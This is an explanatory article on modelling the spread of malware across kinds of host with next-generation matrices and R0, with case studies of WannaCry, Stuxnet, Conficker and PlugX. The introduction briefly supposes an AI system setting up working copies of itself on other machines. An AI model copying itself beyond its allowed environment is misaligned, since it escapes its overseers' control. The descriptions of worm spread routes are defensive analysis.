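# Malware that crosses between kinds of device, and what it shows about models of spread among varied hosts

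## How spread among several kinds of host is modelled, and how malware can test the model

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The IADC Lexicon's *Worm* entry reproduces a US government glossary's definition of a worm as a self-replicating, self-propagating and self-contained program that spreads over networks. A virus instead attaches itself to a program or file and moves when that carrier moves, which is how IEEE, the engineers' association, distinguishes the two. Both are malware, the general name for software written to do harm.

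A botnet is a network of infected machines that one operator controls remotely, usually to send spam, flood websites with traffic or steal bank details. Worms often build botnets, but Torpig, a botnet that stole bank and credit card data, grew without one. *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, by Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, describes how criminals altered ordinary websites so that visitors' browsers fetched the malware. No PC passes Torpig to another by this route. Yet when the researchers took control of the botnet for ten days, they found more than 180,000 infected machines. A large infected population therefore does not prove that malware spreads from machine to machine.

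Much malware stays on one kind of machine, but some crosses between kinds. Stuxnet spread from office computers to isolated industrial machines, and Mirai spread across cameras, video recorders and routers. USB sticks, cloud accounts and software packages can also carry an infection. These hosts differ in ways that affect spread. For example, an office PC may have antivirus software and a user who notices when something is wrong, while a warehouse camera has neither. Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem with malaria, which passes between people and mosquitoes, and their well-developed method is to sort hosts into classes. For malware, a host class is a group of hosts, such as home routers or USB sticks, that catch, pass on and lose an infection at similar rates. The method would apply just as well to an AI system that could set up working copies of itself on other machines.

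### One class of host

The simplest model has a single class of host and two rates. The infection rate is the number of hosts that one infected host infects per day while nearly all hosts are still susceptible. The removal rate is the share of infected hosts that stop being infectious each day, because someone reboots, cleans, patches or unplugs them. If owners clean a tenth of the infected hosts each day, an infection lasts ten days on average. If each infected host infects 0.2 others a day, it then infects an average of two before it is cleaned.

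That total is the basic reproduction number, R0, which in this model is the infection rate divided by the removal rate. The outbreak grows if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, stresses how much R0 depends on the duration of infection. A highly infectious disease can have a small R0 if people recover quickly, and a weakly infectious one can have a large R0 if they stay infectious for long. Likewise, a slow worm on neglected machines may have a larger R0 than a fast one on machines that people clean every day.

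R0 measures infections per generation, so it is a poor guide to how fast an infection spreads. When R0 is 2, the infected population doubles in about a week if infections last ten days, and in about 17 hours if they last one day. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2010), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, point out that no general formula connects R0 to the growth rate in real time. They do prove that R0 exceeds 1 exactly when the number of infections grows.

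R0 also applies only to the start of an outbreak, when every host is still susceptible. Later, patches and earlier infections leave fewer susceptible hosts. The effective reproduction number, R, is the same quantity under the conditions at a given time. In the one-class model it equals R0 times the fraction of hosts still susceptible, so an outbreak with R0 = 2 stops growing once half the machines are immune. Nearly all measurements of real malware give R, because investigators seldom start measuring before the first patch.

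### Two classes and the next-generation matrix

With two classes, a single average will no longer do. An infected camera and an infected router may infect different numbers of hosts, and different kinds. The next-generation matrix, K, keeps these apart. Its entry K_ij is the mean number of class i hosts that one infected class j host infects before its removal. Take cameras as class 1 and routers as class 2, with invented numbers:

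| New infections | From one infected camera | From one infected router |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | K11 = 0.5 | K12 = 0.4 |
| Routers | K21 = 0.5 | K22 = 0.6 |

The diagonal entries, K11 and K22, describe spread within a class. The off-diagonal entries, K12 and K21, describe crossings. (Some authors write the table the other way round. Neal and Theparod (2019), in *The basic reproduction number, R0, in structured populations*, put the infecting type first, which swaps K12 and K21 but leaves R0 unchanged.)

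Suppose a hundred cameras catch the worm. They infect 50 more cameras and 50 routers. Those hundred hosts infect 45 cameras and 55 routers, and the next generation has about 44 cameras and 56 routers. The mix settles at four cameras to every five routers, and from then on each generation is a fixed multiple of the one before. That multiple is R0, and it equals the largest eigenvalue of K. *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0* (Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz, 1990) introduced this definition. Under it, the "typical" infected host in the usual verbal definition of R0 is a host drawn from the settled mix, whatever kind of host started the outbreak.

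For two classes the eigenvalue has an explicit formula:

R0 = ½ [ (K11 + K22) + √( (K11 − K22)² + 4 × K12 × K21 ) ]

In the example, the diagonal entries add up to 1.1. The square of their difference is 0.01, and four times the product of the crossings is 0.8. These add up to 0.81, whose square root is 0.9. R0 is half the sum of 1.1 and 0.9, which is 1, so the outbreak only replaces itself.

If routers can no longer infect cameras, K12 is zero, the square root shrinks to 0.1, and R0 falls to 0.6. Stopping cameras from infecting routers instead has the same effect on R0, because the formula contains the two crossings only as a product. A defender can therefore choose whichever crossing is easier to block. Halving either one lowers R0 to about 0.87.

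The example shows how studying one kind of device at a time can mislead. If one team measures a reproduction number of 0.5 among cameras and another measures 0.6 among routers, each would wrongly conclude that the outbreak as a whole is dying. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz consider a closely related case, in which every class is below 1 on its own and only cross-infection can keep an epidemic going. They treat an unbroken chain of infections within one class as a single clan. A camera that catches the worm from a router starts a chain of two cameras on average, itself included, because 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Those two cameras together infect one router. That router starts a chain of 2.5 routers, which together infect one camera. Each camera infected by a router therefore leads, on average, to one more, and the outbreak neither grows nor shrinks.

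It also shows how precisely the crossings must be measured. If K12 is 0.5 rather than 0.4, R0 is 1.05 and the outbreak grows, but if K12 is 0.3, R0 is 0.94 and the outbreak fades. Few malware investigations can measure a crossing to within 0.1 infections per host, so near the threshold, directly observing whether the population persists is more useful than calculating R0.

### One-way crossings, alternation and random scanning

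Real malware often has a matrix with a simpler shape, and three shapes come up again and again.

In a one-way crossing, class 2 infects class 1 but not the reverse. The product of the two crossing terms is then zero, so R0 is the larger of the two diagonal entries. The crossing may do great damage in class 1, but it adds nothing to R0. An extreme case is the dead-end host, which can catch the infection but does not pass it on.

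Early case counts can suggest growth in an outbreak that will die out. Brouwer gives a matrix in which each case of one type causes 0.8 new cases of its own type and 0.4 of a second type, while each case of the second type causes 0.7 of its own and none of the first. A case of the first type therefore causes 1.2 infections on average, which looks like an epidemic, but R0 is 0.8. Starting from a hundred cases of the first type, the next five generations number 120, 124, 119, 109 and 97, so cases rise for two generations and then decline from there on.

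In a strict alternation, neither class can infect its own kind. Malaria passes from person to mosquito to person, and malware that spreads only by USB stick passes from computer to stick to computer. Both diagonal entries are therefore zero, and R0 is the square root of K12 × K21. If an infected computer infects four sticks on average and an infected stick infects half a computer, each infected computer leads to two more. R0 is the square root of 2, about 1.41, because that doubling takes two generations. Brouwer notes that a modeller who counts only one of the classes as "new infections" gets the product, here 2, instead of its square root. Both versions cross 1 at the same point, so either works as a threshold, but their sizes can't be compared. A published reproduction number for malware that alternates is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hosts it counts.

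The remaining shape of matrix comes from indiscriminate scanning. A worm that tries internet addresses at random hits cameras and routers in the same proportions whether a camera or a router is scanning. Mirai scanned more or less in this way. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz call the general case separable mixing, and R0 is then the sum of the diagonal entries, K11 + K22. Suppose that 60 percent of successful hits land on cameras and 40 percent on routers, and that an infected camera infects 1.5 hosts before removal and an infected router 0.5. The camera entry K11 is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, the router entry K22 is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and R0 is 1.1, although neither class would sustain the worm alone. An investigator can fill in the whole matrix without tracing who infected whom, because it depends only on each class's share of the new infections and the number of hosts that one of its members infects.

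### Seeding can hide a reproduction number below 1

The model so far assumes that only infected hosts cause new infections. A botnet's operator can also keep starting new infections, called seeds, from a server, by email or through altered websites. With enough seeds, a botnet can hold its size for years even if each infected host infects fewer than one other on average.

The arithmetic is a geometric series. When R is below 1, one seed leads to R further infections in the next generation, R² in the one after, and so on, and the whole family including the seed comes to 1/(1 − R). In a steady state,

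infected hosts = seeds per day × mean infected lifetime in days ÷ (1 − R)

An operator who seeds 1,000 hosts a day, with infections that last one day and R = 0.9, keeps 10,000 hosts infected. Nine in ten of them caught the malware from another victim, so an investigator who examines a random sample will mostly find host-to-host infections. The spread is still not self-sustaining. If the seeding stops, the number of infected hosts falls by about a tenth each day and halves in about a week.

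The same 10,000 hosts could come from 5,000 seeds a day with R = 0.5, or from 10,000 seeds a day with no contagion. Even an accurate count of infected machines cannot distinguish the two cases. An investigator needs either the share of new infections that are seeds or data from a period when the operator stops seeding.

In a country without endemic malaria, infected travellers can seed local spread, and doctors can identify imported cases by asking patients about recent journeys. *How absolute is zero?* (Cohen and colleagues, 2010) estimates the reproduction number from the ratio of local to imported cases. Nine local cases for each imported one imply a reproduction number of 0.9, one for one implies 0.5, and one local case for every three imported implies 0.25. *A sticky situation*, a study of how stable malaria elimination has proved, reports 249,250 imported cases and 4,993 local ones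 in 30 countries. Its estimates of the yearly reproduction number with control measures in place averaged about 0.04, and a few large outbreaks accounted for much of that average.

Epidemiologists can use a patient's travel history to help tell an imported case from local spread, but an infected router has no such history. Malware investigators can sometimes use the address an attack came from to tell whether the operator infected a device directly or another infected device passed the malware on. This method can fail because an operator can also launch attacks from machines that look like ordinary victims.

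Seeding can hide a low R even better when there are several classes of host. In the earlier example of cameras and routers, suppose that routers can no longer infect cameras, an operator seeds 1,000 cameras a day, and each infection lasts one day. The steady state then has 2,000 infected cameras and 2,500 infected routers. Most of the infected hosts are routers, which the operator never seeded, and a survey of routers alone would suggest a worm that spreads well among them, even though R is only 0.6.

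### What investigators can count

Four sources supply most of the numbers on real outbreaks, and they go wrong in different ways.

A network telescope is a block of internet addresses that no machine uses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send traffic there, so what arrives comes largely from scanning worms and misconfigured equipment. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) used this technique to show that the Code-Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. The data came from monitors on a university campus network and on two networks at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2001). These few monitoring points were enough because Code-Red picked its targets at random. A telescope cannot detect malware that spreads by USB stick or only inside a company's own network. It can also miss short infections. If a telescope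 covers one address in 256, a host that sends ten random probes before someone reboots it has a 96 percent chance of missing the telescope.

Honeypots are decoy machines set up to look vulnerable. They catch a copy of the malware and record the attacking host's address, which makes them one of the few sources of direct evidence about crossings. But a decoy that imitates a router attracts malware that attacks routers, so the data only show attacks on the kinds of device the researchers thought to imitate.

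A sinkhole is a server that defenders run at an internet address that infected machines contact for instructions. Stone-Gross and colleagues built theirs by registering web domains that Torpig was due to look up. Each Torpig infection sent its own identifier, so they could compare the number of infections with the number of internet addresses. eWeek reported 1,247,642 addresses over the ten days against roughly 182,800 infected machines, or nearly seven addresses per machine. Internet providers reassign addresses, and a PC that reconnects under a new one looks like a new victim. Address counts can also be too low, since many machines in an office or home may share a single address. Moore and colleagues, who studied Code-Red, concluded that address counts do not accurately measure a worm's spread over periods longer than 24 hours.

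When infected machines change addresses, counting by address makes infections look shorter as well as more numerous. One infection that lasts ten days under five addresses looks like five infections of two days each. A count of the hosts infected at one moment is much less affected, because a machine uses only one address at a time. Infected lifetimes are also hard to measure because a PC switched off for the night looks the same from outside as one that has been cleaned. Moore and colleagues found that Code-Red's activity rose and fell with the time of day.

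A sinkhole also misses every infected machine without an internet connection, and it gives no information about where a machine caught the malware.

Infection logs can fill that gap. Antivirus programs record what they find and when, company networks record connections, and some malware, including Stuxnet, stores a list of the machines it has passed through. A list like Stuxnet's can show who infected whom, which is what K requires. But analysts have only the copies that somebody found and sent in, so whole branches of the outbreak may be missing. Antivirus records are also a biased sample, because they come from protected machines, where infections tend to be rarer and shorter than elsewhere.

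### A test with one class: WannaCry

Such data can be used to test whether an epidemic model fits real malware. In *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022) did this for WannaCry, a 2017 worm that encrypted the files of more than 200,000 Windows computers and demanded a ransom. They used recordings from a closed network of 51 virtual machines, all running the same vulnerable version of Windows. The recordings covered fifteen runs with different scanning speeds, each starting from one infected machine. Each run produced a trace listing when successive machines first tried to infect others.

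The researchers compared their own model with standard ones, in which a host can be susceptible, infected and, in some versions, recovered or infected but not yet infectious. The recorded machines paused and resumed their attacks, and the gaps between attempts were far more uneven than a constant rate would produce. So the researchers added a dormant state, in which an infected host temporarily stops attacking. They scored each model on how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. The model with the dormant state scored best on 14 of the 15 traces. The exception was the slowest run, where almost nothing happened until several machines showed signs of infection at once near the end.

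Dormancy does not change R0 in this model. A host can recover only while it is active, so the total time it spends attacking is the same with or without pauses, and R0 is still the infection rate divided by the recovery rate. The pauses change the timing. Anyone who only wants to know whether an outbreak can grow can therefore ignore dormancy, but it can mislead anyone judging from the outside whether the outbreak is over, since a quiet host may still be infected.

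The fit is less solid than 14 out of 15 suggests. Each run infected only five to ten machines, which is little data for estimating four rates. The team warn that the traces with few infections give unreliable estimates and that in some traces different combinations of rates explain the data equally well. In five of the fifteen traces, the published averages for the rates of going dormant and of waking up are both near 0.5, with a standard deviation of almost 0.3, about the same as for numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. Dividing the average infection rate by the average recovery rate, a crude estimate of R0, gives a value above 1 in nine traces and below 1 in the other six. Scanning speed differed between the runs, but the uncertainty in the rates could produce much of this variation on its own. The experiment is good evidence that infected machines pause, but weak evidence about WannaCry's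 reproduction number, even in a laboratory.

It also covers only one class of machine, so K is a single number and there are no crossings to measure. Models with several classes existed by then. Chernikova and colleagues mention one that includes carrier devices, which hold malware written for a different operating system, and another that includes removable drives. They found that only one earlier study had fitted a model to real traces, and that model was a simple one with a single class. The other earlier models, including the two with carrier devices and removable drives, had been worked out only on paper.

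Outbreaks that crossed between kinds of device can supply the missing test if investigators can answer four questions about them. Which kinds of device were infected, and did each pass the infection on or only receive it? How often did the malware cross from one kind to another, compared with how often it spread within a kind? How long did an infection last on each kind before a reboot, clean-up or patch ended it? Was the spread self-sustaining, or did the number of infected devices fall once the operator stopped planting new infections?

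## Stuxnet: from office computers to isolated industrial machines

Stuxnet is a Windows worm built to sabotage industrial machinery in Iran, most likely the centrifuges that enrich uranium at Natanz. The security company VirusBlokAda reported it on 17 June 2010, at least a year after it was created. It suits the matrix well because it passed through several kinds of host and each copy carried a list of the computers it had been on. We can learn a good deal from it about which kinds of host took part, less about how often it crossed between them, and almost nothing about how long infections lasted.

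### Five classes of host

Stuxnet targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run motors, valves and pumps. Engineers use software called Step 7 on a Windows computer to program Siemens controllers, which then run on their own. Most of these Windows computers have no network connection, according to a February 2011 dossier by the antivirus company Symantec, so engineers often move data to and from them on USB sticks.

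This gives five host classes: networked Windows PCs, USB sticks, Step 7 project files, offline programming computers and controllers. A project file holds the program for a plant's controllers. It counts as a host because it could be infected, carry the worm elsewhere and pass it on. The table shows which classes could infect which in the 2009 and 2010 versions, with the infecting classes across the top, as in K.

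| New infections | Networked PC | USB stick | Project file | Offline programming computer | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked PCs | yes | yes | if the PC has Step 7 | no | no |
| USB sticks | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Project files | if the PC has Step 7 | no | when people copy them | yes | no |
| Offline programming computers | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Controllers | if the PC programs one | no | no | yes | no |

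Stuxnet spread from an infected PC to others on its local network through flaws in Windows and through shared folders. It also copied itself to USB sticks plugged into the PC. From March 2010, viewing the contents of an infected stick was enough to infect another computer. On a computer with Step 7, the worm altered project files so that it would run again wherever an engineer opened them. If the computer was connected to a controller of the right type, the worm changed the controller's code and hid the change.

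The controllers' column contains no "yes", so they were dead-end hosts, and removing them from K does not change R0. Offline programming computers could pass the worm on, but only through USB sticks and project files, and there were presumably far fewer of them than office PCs. The crossing that mattered most to the attackers therefore added little to the worm's spread, so the size of the outbreak is a poor guide to whether the sabotage worked.

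### From project files to a general worm

The earliest known version spread much more narrowly. Someone submitted a copy to a malware scanning service in November 2007, but Symantec's analysts identified it only years later. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, shows that it spread only through Step 7 project files. If someone plugged a USB stick into an infected computer, the worm infected any Step 7 projects on the stick. It also infected projects on the computer's own disk, and engineers might then email those projects to colleagues.

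In this version's matrix, infection alternates between computers and files, except when people copy infected files. An engineer who emails an infected project to three colleagues creates three more infected files, whether or not anyone opens them. An office PC without Step 7 couldn't catch this version, so the susceptible population consisted of engineers' computers, which were also the most likely to lead to a controller.

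Version 0.5 stopped spreading on 4 July 2009. Twelve days earlier, the attackers had compiled its successor, which could infect ordinary Windows PCs over a network or from a USB stick. The worm could now keep spreading among this large class of hosts alone, which gave it many more chances to reach a USB stick on its way to a plant but also made it more likely to be discovered.

Researchers can only infer why the attackers accepted that risk. McDonald and colleagues think that version 0.5 had not fully achieved its purpose. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, suggests that the attackers had lost the means to infect authorised staff directly, or that other contractors, whom they could not reach, had installed the equipment.

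### What Symantec counted

Symantec had two sets of data. The first came from the servers that infected computers contacted for instructions. Symantec began monitoring this traffic on 20 July 2010 and had seen about 100,000 infected computers by 29 September, some 60 percent of them in Iran. Each message included the computer's name and its address on the internal network, so Symantec could count computers as well as internet addresses. There were just over 40,000 internet addresses, about one for every two and a half computers. Counting addresses would therefore have greatly underestimated the number of infected computers, although it had overestimated the number for Torpig.

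The 100,000 figure is a running total, so the number infected at any one moment was probably smaller. Monitoring started a week after Symantec added Stuxnet to its antivirus product by name, so the count misses the early growth. It also leaves out every computer without an internet connection, including the offline programming computers.

On 22 August, reports of new infections in Iran stopped. Symantec thought it much more likely that Iran had blocked connections to the servers than that R there had suddenly fallen to zero. If so, the worm may have kept spreading in Iran unrecorded, and the 60 percent figure for Iran is probably too low, because new infections in other countries could still be recorded for five more weeks.

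The second set of data came from the worm itself. Whenever Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the time, the computer's name and the name of its Windows network, or domain, to a list inside the new copy. Symantec pooled 3,280 different copies from its own collection and those of six other companies. The lists in these copies recorded about 12,000 infections in 1,800 domains. All of these infections traced back to ten initial infections in five organisations with a presence in Iran, between June 2009 and May 2010. Three of the ten occurred in one organisation on the same day, apparently because someone plugged one infected USB stick into three computers. The attackers may therefore have needed to introduce the worm only eight times.

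Seeding therefore accounted for ten of the 12,000 recorded infections, and other infected hosts for the rest. These records distinguish seeding from later spread far more clearly than a count of infected machines could, but they cover only recovered copies. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* traced all 100,000 infections to the same ten machines, which goes beyond the data. Symantec believed that another, undiscovered variant had probably existed, and that variant could have had its own initial infections.

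### What the infection trees can and cannot show

Records of which computer infected which seem well suited to estimating a reproduction number. Of the 12,000 infections, 11,990 came from another infected computer. That is an average of 0.999 new infections per computer, which appears to put the worm at the threshold of 1.

The result is an artefact. Every infection except the initial ones has one source, so the average is always 1 minus the ratio of initial infections to all infections. This is just under 1 when a few initial infections lead to many others. Suppose a worm starts on one computer and each infected computer infects two others, for ten generations. R is 2, but the average across the 2,047 infected computers is 0.9995, because about half of them belong to the last generation and have not yet infected anything.

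The malaria researchers use the same arithmetic in their estimate from local and imported cases. It works for them because infections keep arriving from abroad and most chains of local cases have ended. Stuxnet met neither condition, since it began with a handful of initial infections and the chains they started were still growing while antivirus companies were collecting copies.

The size of the largest tree is better evidence. The March 2010 variant had one known initial infection and accounts for 69 percent of the recorded total, or about 8,300 computers. If R had been 0.9, one initial infection would have led to an average of ten infections, including itself. A tree of thousands would then be almost impossible, unless a few computers each infected a huge number of others. R was therefore probably above 1, or very close to it, for at least part of the spring and summer of 2010. An analyst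 would need more complete trees to say how far above 1 it was.

The list inside each copy contains the computers that came before it in the chain but none of the side branches, so when copies are missing, the trees lack branches needed to estimate R. A computer that infected nothing further appears in the data only if someone recovered the copy made there. Since there were 3,280 copies, the trees can have at most 3,280 end points, and at least 8,720 of the 12,000 computers, or 73 percent, must have a recorded successor. This minimum follows from how the companies gathered the data, regardless of how the worm actually spread. Symantec noticed that its trees consisted mostly of long chains in which each computer infected just one other. It attributed this partly to limits in the worm's code, but more to the missing copies.

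The trees give a minimum for crossings between organisations. Of the 1,800 domains, 1,795 were not among the initial targets, so the first infection in each must have come from another domain. At least 15 percent of the recorded transmissions therefore crossed between domains. This measure is rough because a company can have several domains and unrelated small offices can use the same default name. The trees also omit USB sticks. An infection may have passed from one computer to the next through a stick, a project file or a network connection, so the off-diagonal entries of K remain unknown.

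*Stuxnet* (2014), a study of more than 2,000 copies of the worm by Kaspersky, another antivirus company, shows how much the worm's spread could depend on a single crossing from one company to another. Kaspersky traced the March 2010 outbreak to an infection on 23 March at Behpajooh, an industrial automation firm in Isfahan. On 24 April the worm reached the network of what was most likely Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. From there it spread to thousands of computers within two or three months, and by July it had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. Two of the 2009 infections never left the companies where they began, and Behpajooh's other two infections, in June 2009 and May 2010, hardly spread either.

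The code cannot explain all of this, since the April 2010 variant was almost identical to the one from March. Symantec suggested that the March infection might have started in a department with weaker security, or that the sample was skewed. Kaspersky pointed to the steelmaker's links with dozens of other enterprises. Timing may also have mattered, since four of the five initial infections with the April variant happened in mid-May, about seven weeks after the March one. If infections doubled every two weeks (an invented figure), that head start alone would make the March outbreak eleven times larger. A single R for Stuxnet would average over a small engineering office and a steelworks, but the outcome depended on whether the worm got from one to the other.

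### A model of computers and USB sticks

Theorists responded to worms like Stuxnet by giving removable drives a class of their own. In the model of Zhu, Yang and Ren (2012), in *Modeling and analysis of the spread of computer virus*, computers can be susceptible, infected or recovered, while drives are either susceptible or infected. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling and Bifurcation Research of a Worm Propagation Dynamical System*, name Stuxnet among their motives and write out a similar model with quarantine added. Without the details of the quarantine, its two central equations are:

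dI/dt = a × S × I + b × S × U/N − r × I

dU/dt = b × V × I/N − c × M × U/N

Here I is the number of infected computers, S the number of susceptible ones, M the number that antivirus software protects, and N the total. U and V are the numbers of infected and clean sticks. The constant a sets the rate of infection over the network, b the rate at which sticks and computers infect each other, and r the removal rate for infected computers. The last term describes sticks losing their infection when someone plugs them into protected computers, at a rate set by c.

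With computers as class 1 and sticks as class 2, the entries of K follow directly:

- K11 = a × S/r, the computers that one infected computer infects over the network.
- K21 = b × V/(r × N), the sticks that it infects.
- K12 = b × S/(c × M), the computers that one infected stick infects.
- K22 = 0, because sticks do not infect each other.

The malware can keep spreading if K11 + K12 × K21 is greater than 1. This sum is the number of computers that an infected computer reaches directly plus the number it reaches through USB sticks.

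If b and c are equal, K12, the entry for sticks, is the ratio of susceptible to protected computers. If there are four susceptible computers for each protected one, a stick infects four on average before a protected computer cleans it. If no computer has protection, the stick stays infectious for ever. In this model, antivirus software therefore both protects the computer and cleans the sticks that visitors bring.

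Wang, Xue and Xue (2023), in *Dynamic analysis and optimal control of worm propagation model*, leave out network spread, so the worm can only alternate between computers and USB sticks, and R0 is the square root of the two crossing terms multiplied together. In their numerical example where the worm persists, the chosen rates imply a settled population of 75 computers and one stick. The paper prints an R0 of 1.067 for this example, but its own formula gives 1.46. For the example where the worm dies out, it prints 0.0039 instead of 0.088. Both printed figures are half the number under the square root sign. Correcting them doesn't move either R0 across the threshold of 1, but the same error would make any outbreak with an R0 between 1 and 1.41 appear to be dying out when it was growing.

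Stuxnet shows one reason such models are hard to fit to records of real malware. The models use an average rate of contact between USB sticks and computers, but most sticks probably stay within one office or firm. Electrical Engineering Portal's *How Stuxnet PLC Virus Spreads Part 2* describes a worm that moved slowly between sites, typically by stick, and quickly within a site over the network. In *Influence of Removable Devices' Heterouse on the Propagation of Malware*, Han, Li and colleagues gave sticks different rates of use within an area, in neighbouring areas and further away, which significantly changed the course of the simulated outbreak. A realistic matrix for Stuxnet would therefore need separate classes for separate sites, and far more data to fill it.

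### The limits in Stuxnet's own code

Stuxnet's authors also restricted its spread in ways that these models leave out. After an infected stick had infected three computers, the worm deleted its copy from the stick. K12 could therefore never exceed 3, however many computers the stick visited. With four susceptible computers for each protected one, the cap lowers the average from 4 to 1.95. (The chance of reaching a first computer is 0.8, a second 0.64 and a third 0.51, and these add up to the average.)

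For Stuxnet to keep spreading by USB alone, K12 × K21 had to exceed 1. Because each stick could infect at most three computers, every three infected computers had to infect more than one stick on average. At an average of 1.95 computers per stick, every two infected computers had to infect slightly more than one. Any spread over the network would lower the requirement. If each infected computer infected 0.7 others directly, and each stick infected the full three, more than one stick for every ten computers would be enough.

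The worm also limited its spread by age, copying itself to a stick only if the infection was less than 21 days old. Three weeks is usually long enough in an office where people exchange files by stick. It was harder for each stick to then reach computers that were still susceptible, especially as the worm infected more of a site's computers or owners installed patches. The two limits slowed the spread by stick but could not ensure that it died out, and neither applied to infection over a local network.

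The stop date was the only absolute limit on Stuxnet's spread. One of the network routes closed on 1 June 2011, and the worm stopped infecting anything after 24 June 2012. R then fell to zero on every computer with a correct clock, whatever it had been before. Conficker and PlugX, which also spread on USB sticks, stayed active for many years, but the stop date makes it impossible to tell whether Stuxnet could have done the same.

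### How the worm reached the centrifuges, and how long it stayed

The infection trees show where Stuxnet started but not how it reached its target. Symantec suggested, in what it labelled speculation, that a contractor or insider brought the worm into the plant and a USB stick carried it across the final gap to a programming computer. Langner, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), said more definitely that the attackers infected contractors, who sooner or later carried their laptops and USB sticks on site. Most of the initial victims were industrial automation firms, which fits this account. Tofino's *How Stuxnet Spreads* traced routes into an imaginary plant that followed its vendor's security advice. Such an exercise can show that a crossing was possible, but not which one happened.

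The attackers may not have relied only on USB sticks, even to reach the contractors. The first known infection, in June 2009, occurred about 12 hours after they compiled the worm. Kaspersky considers this too little time for a stick to have travelled from the attackers to the victim.

The evidence that Stuxnet reached its target is indirect but substantial. McDonald and colleagues found that version 0.5 checked for equipment labels and an arrangement of centrifuges that match what is publicly known of Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010. This exceeded the usual breakage rate, and Stuxnet could explain it, although centrifuges of this type often broke anyway. In 2014, Kaspersky was still not certain of the intended site.

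Iran had probably replaced most or all of those centrifuges before the March 2010 variant of Stuxnet first infected anything. If Stuxnet did break them, an earlier version probably did the damage, not the March 2010 variant, which accounts for 69 percent of the recorded infections. Few copies of the June 2009 variant have been found, so how far it spread is unknown. A worm can evidently reach a well-isolated target without a large outbreak if its operators choose the right computers to infect first.

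There is very little evidence about removal. The lists inside the worm's copies record when each infection began but not when it ended, so they can't be used to estimate a removal rate for any class. On 2 August 2010 Microsoft patched the flaw that let the worm run from USB sticks, and on 14 September it patched another that the worm used on local networks, but offline computers do not receive patches automatically. Even on an isolated network, a newer version of the worm that arrived on one stick could update the copies on other infected computers.

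Controllers would have been harder still to clean. Stuxnet hid its code from engineers who inspected a controller, and the controller kept running that code after they disconnected the programming computer. While an infected computer stayed connected, the worm repeated its infection routine every 15 minutes, so an engineer who restored the controller before cleaning the computer would soon have had to restore it again. The only clue to how long these infections lasted is the delay before the sabotage. The later versions watched the machinery for about 13 days before interfering with it, and version 0.5 could wait about 30, so any controller that carried out an attack must have stayed infected for at least that long.

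## Conficker and PlugX: how long infections last on computers and USB sticks

Conficker and a variant of PlugX show how long a worm lasts when nobody switches it off, which Stuxnet can't show because it had a stop date. Both are Windows worms that spread by USB stick, and both kept infecting computers after their operators had lost or abandoned them. With no operator seeding new infections, the number of infected computers depends only on how fast hosts infect each other and how fast people clean or retire them. Defenders ran sinkholes for both worms, in Conficker's case for almost six years.

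### Conficker grew without its operators

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and at first spread only over networks. An infected computer tried internet addresses until it found a Windows machine that lacked a recent security patch and had no firewall blocking the connection. On 29 December the operators released a version that could also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords, even to patched computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) report in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that the worm then spread even faster. Because the operators added both routes at once, the speed-up does not show how much the USB sticks contributed.

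Each infected computer looked for instructions at 250 new web domains a day. From early 2009 a coalition of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, registered or blocked these domains before the operators could use them, and sinkholes recorded the computers that connected to them. The group made two mistakes in March, which let the operators update part of the botnet. In April some of the infected computers began to display a program that sold fake antivirus software. The operators largely abandoned the botnet after that.

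The number of infected computers nevertheless kept rising in most countries until around the end of 2010. No operator was planting new infections, so R must have been above 1 for much of that time, even though every relevant patch was already available. This is much stronger evidence of self-sustaining spread than Stuxnet's infection trees. Asghari and colleagues think growth stopped because the worm ran out of unprotected computers. Infections mostly peaked earlier in countries where they grew faster, which fits this explanation.

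### How fast the infections disappeared

To measure the decline, Asghari and colleagues used sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 for 62 countries. For each country, they divided the average number of different internet addresses seen per hour by the number of broadband subscribers. They discarded the 10 percent of weekly values furthest from the surrounding trend, since most sudden drops came from sinkholes that had stopped working. Then they fitted a curve that rises in an S shape to a peak and then falls by a constant percentage each week. The curves accounted for at least 95 percent of the variation in every country.

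In the median country, infections fell by 0.9 percent a week, or 37 percent a year. At that rate they halve in about a year and a half. The annual decline ranged from about 23 percent in the slowest countries to more than 50 percent in the fastest. Nearly a million computers were still infected after six years. The internet data company DomainTools reported that more than 700,000 infected addresses were still routinely requesting instructions nearly seven years after the worm appeared.

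This rate of decline is lower than the removal rate, because some computers caught the worm while others were losing it. In the one-class model,

weekly decline = removal rate × (1 − R)

so a decline of 0.9 percent a week fits very different lifetimes:

| R during the decline | Removal rate per week | Mean duration of an infection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 111 weeks |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 56 weeks |
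| 0.9 | 9% | 11 weeks |
| 0.95 | 18% | 6 weeks |

The sinkhole data give only an upper limit, about two years, for the average length of an infection. Asghari and colleagues tried standard epidemic models, which estimate the rates of infection and removal separately, but for some countries different combinations of the two rates fitted equally well. Chernikova and colleagues had the same problem with WannaCry.

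Some cleaned computers were certainly reinfected. Two North American internet providers told Asghari's team that some customers caught the worm again soon after cleaning their computers. The Honeynet Project, a volunteer group of security researchers, heard from organisations whose cleaned machines were reinfected after a reboot, and wrote a program to immunise computers against the worm. R was therefore above zero during the decline, and the average infection lasted less than 111 weeks, but how much less can't be determined from these reports.

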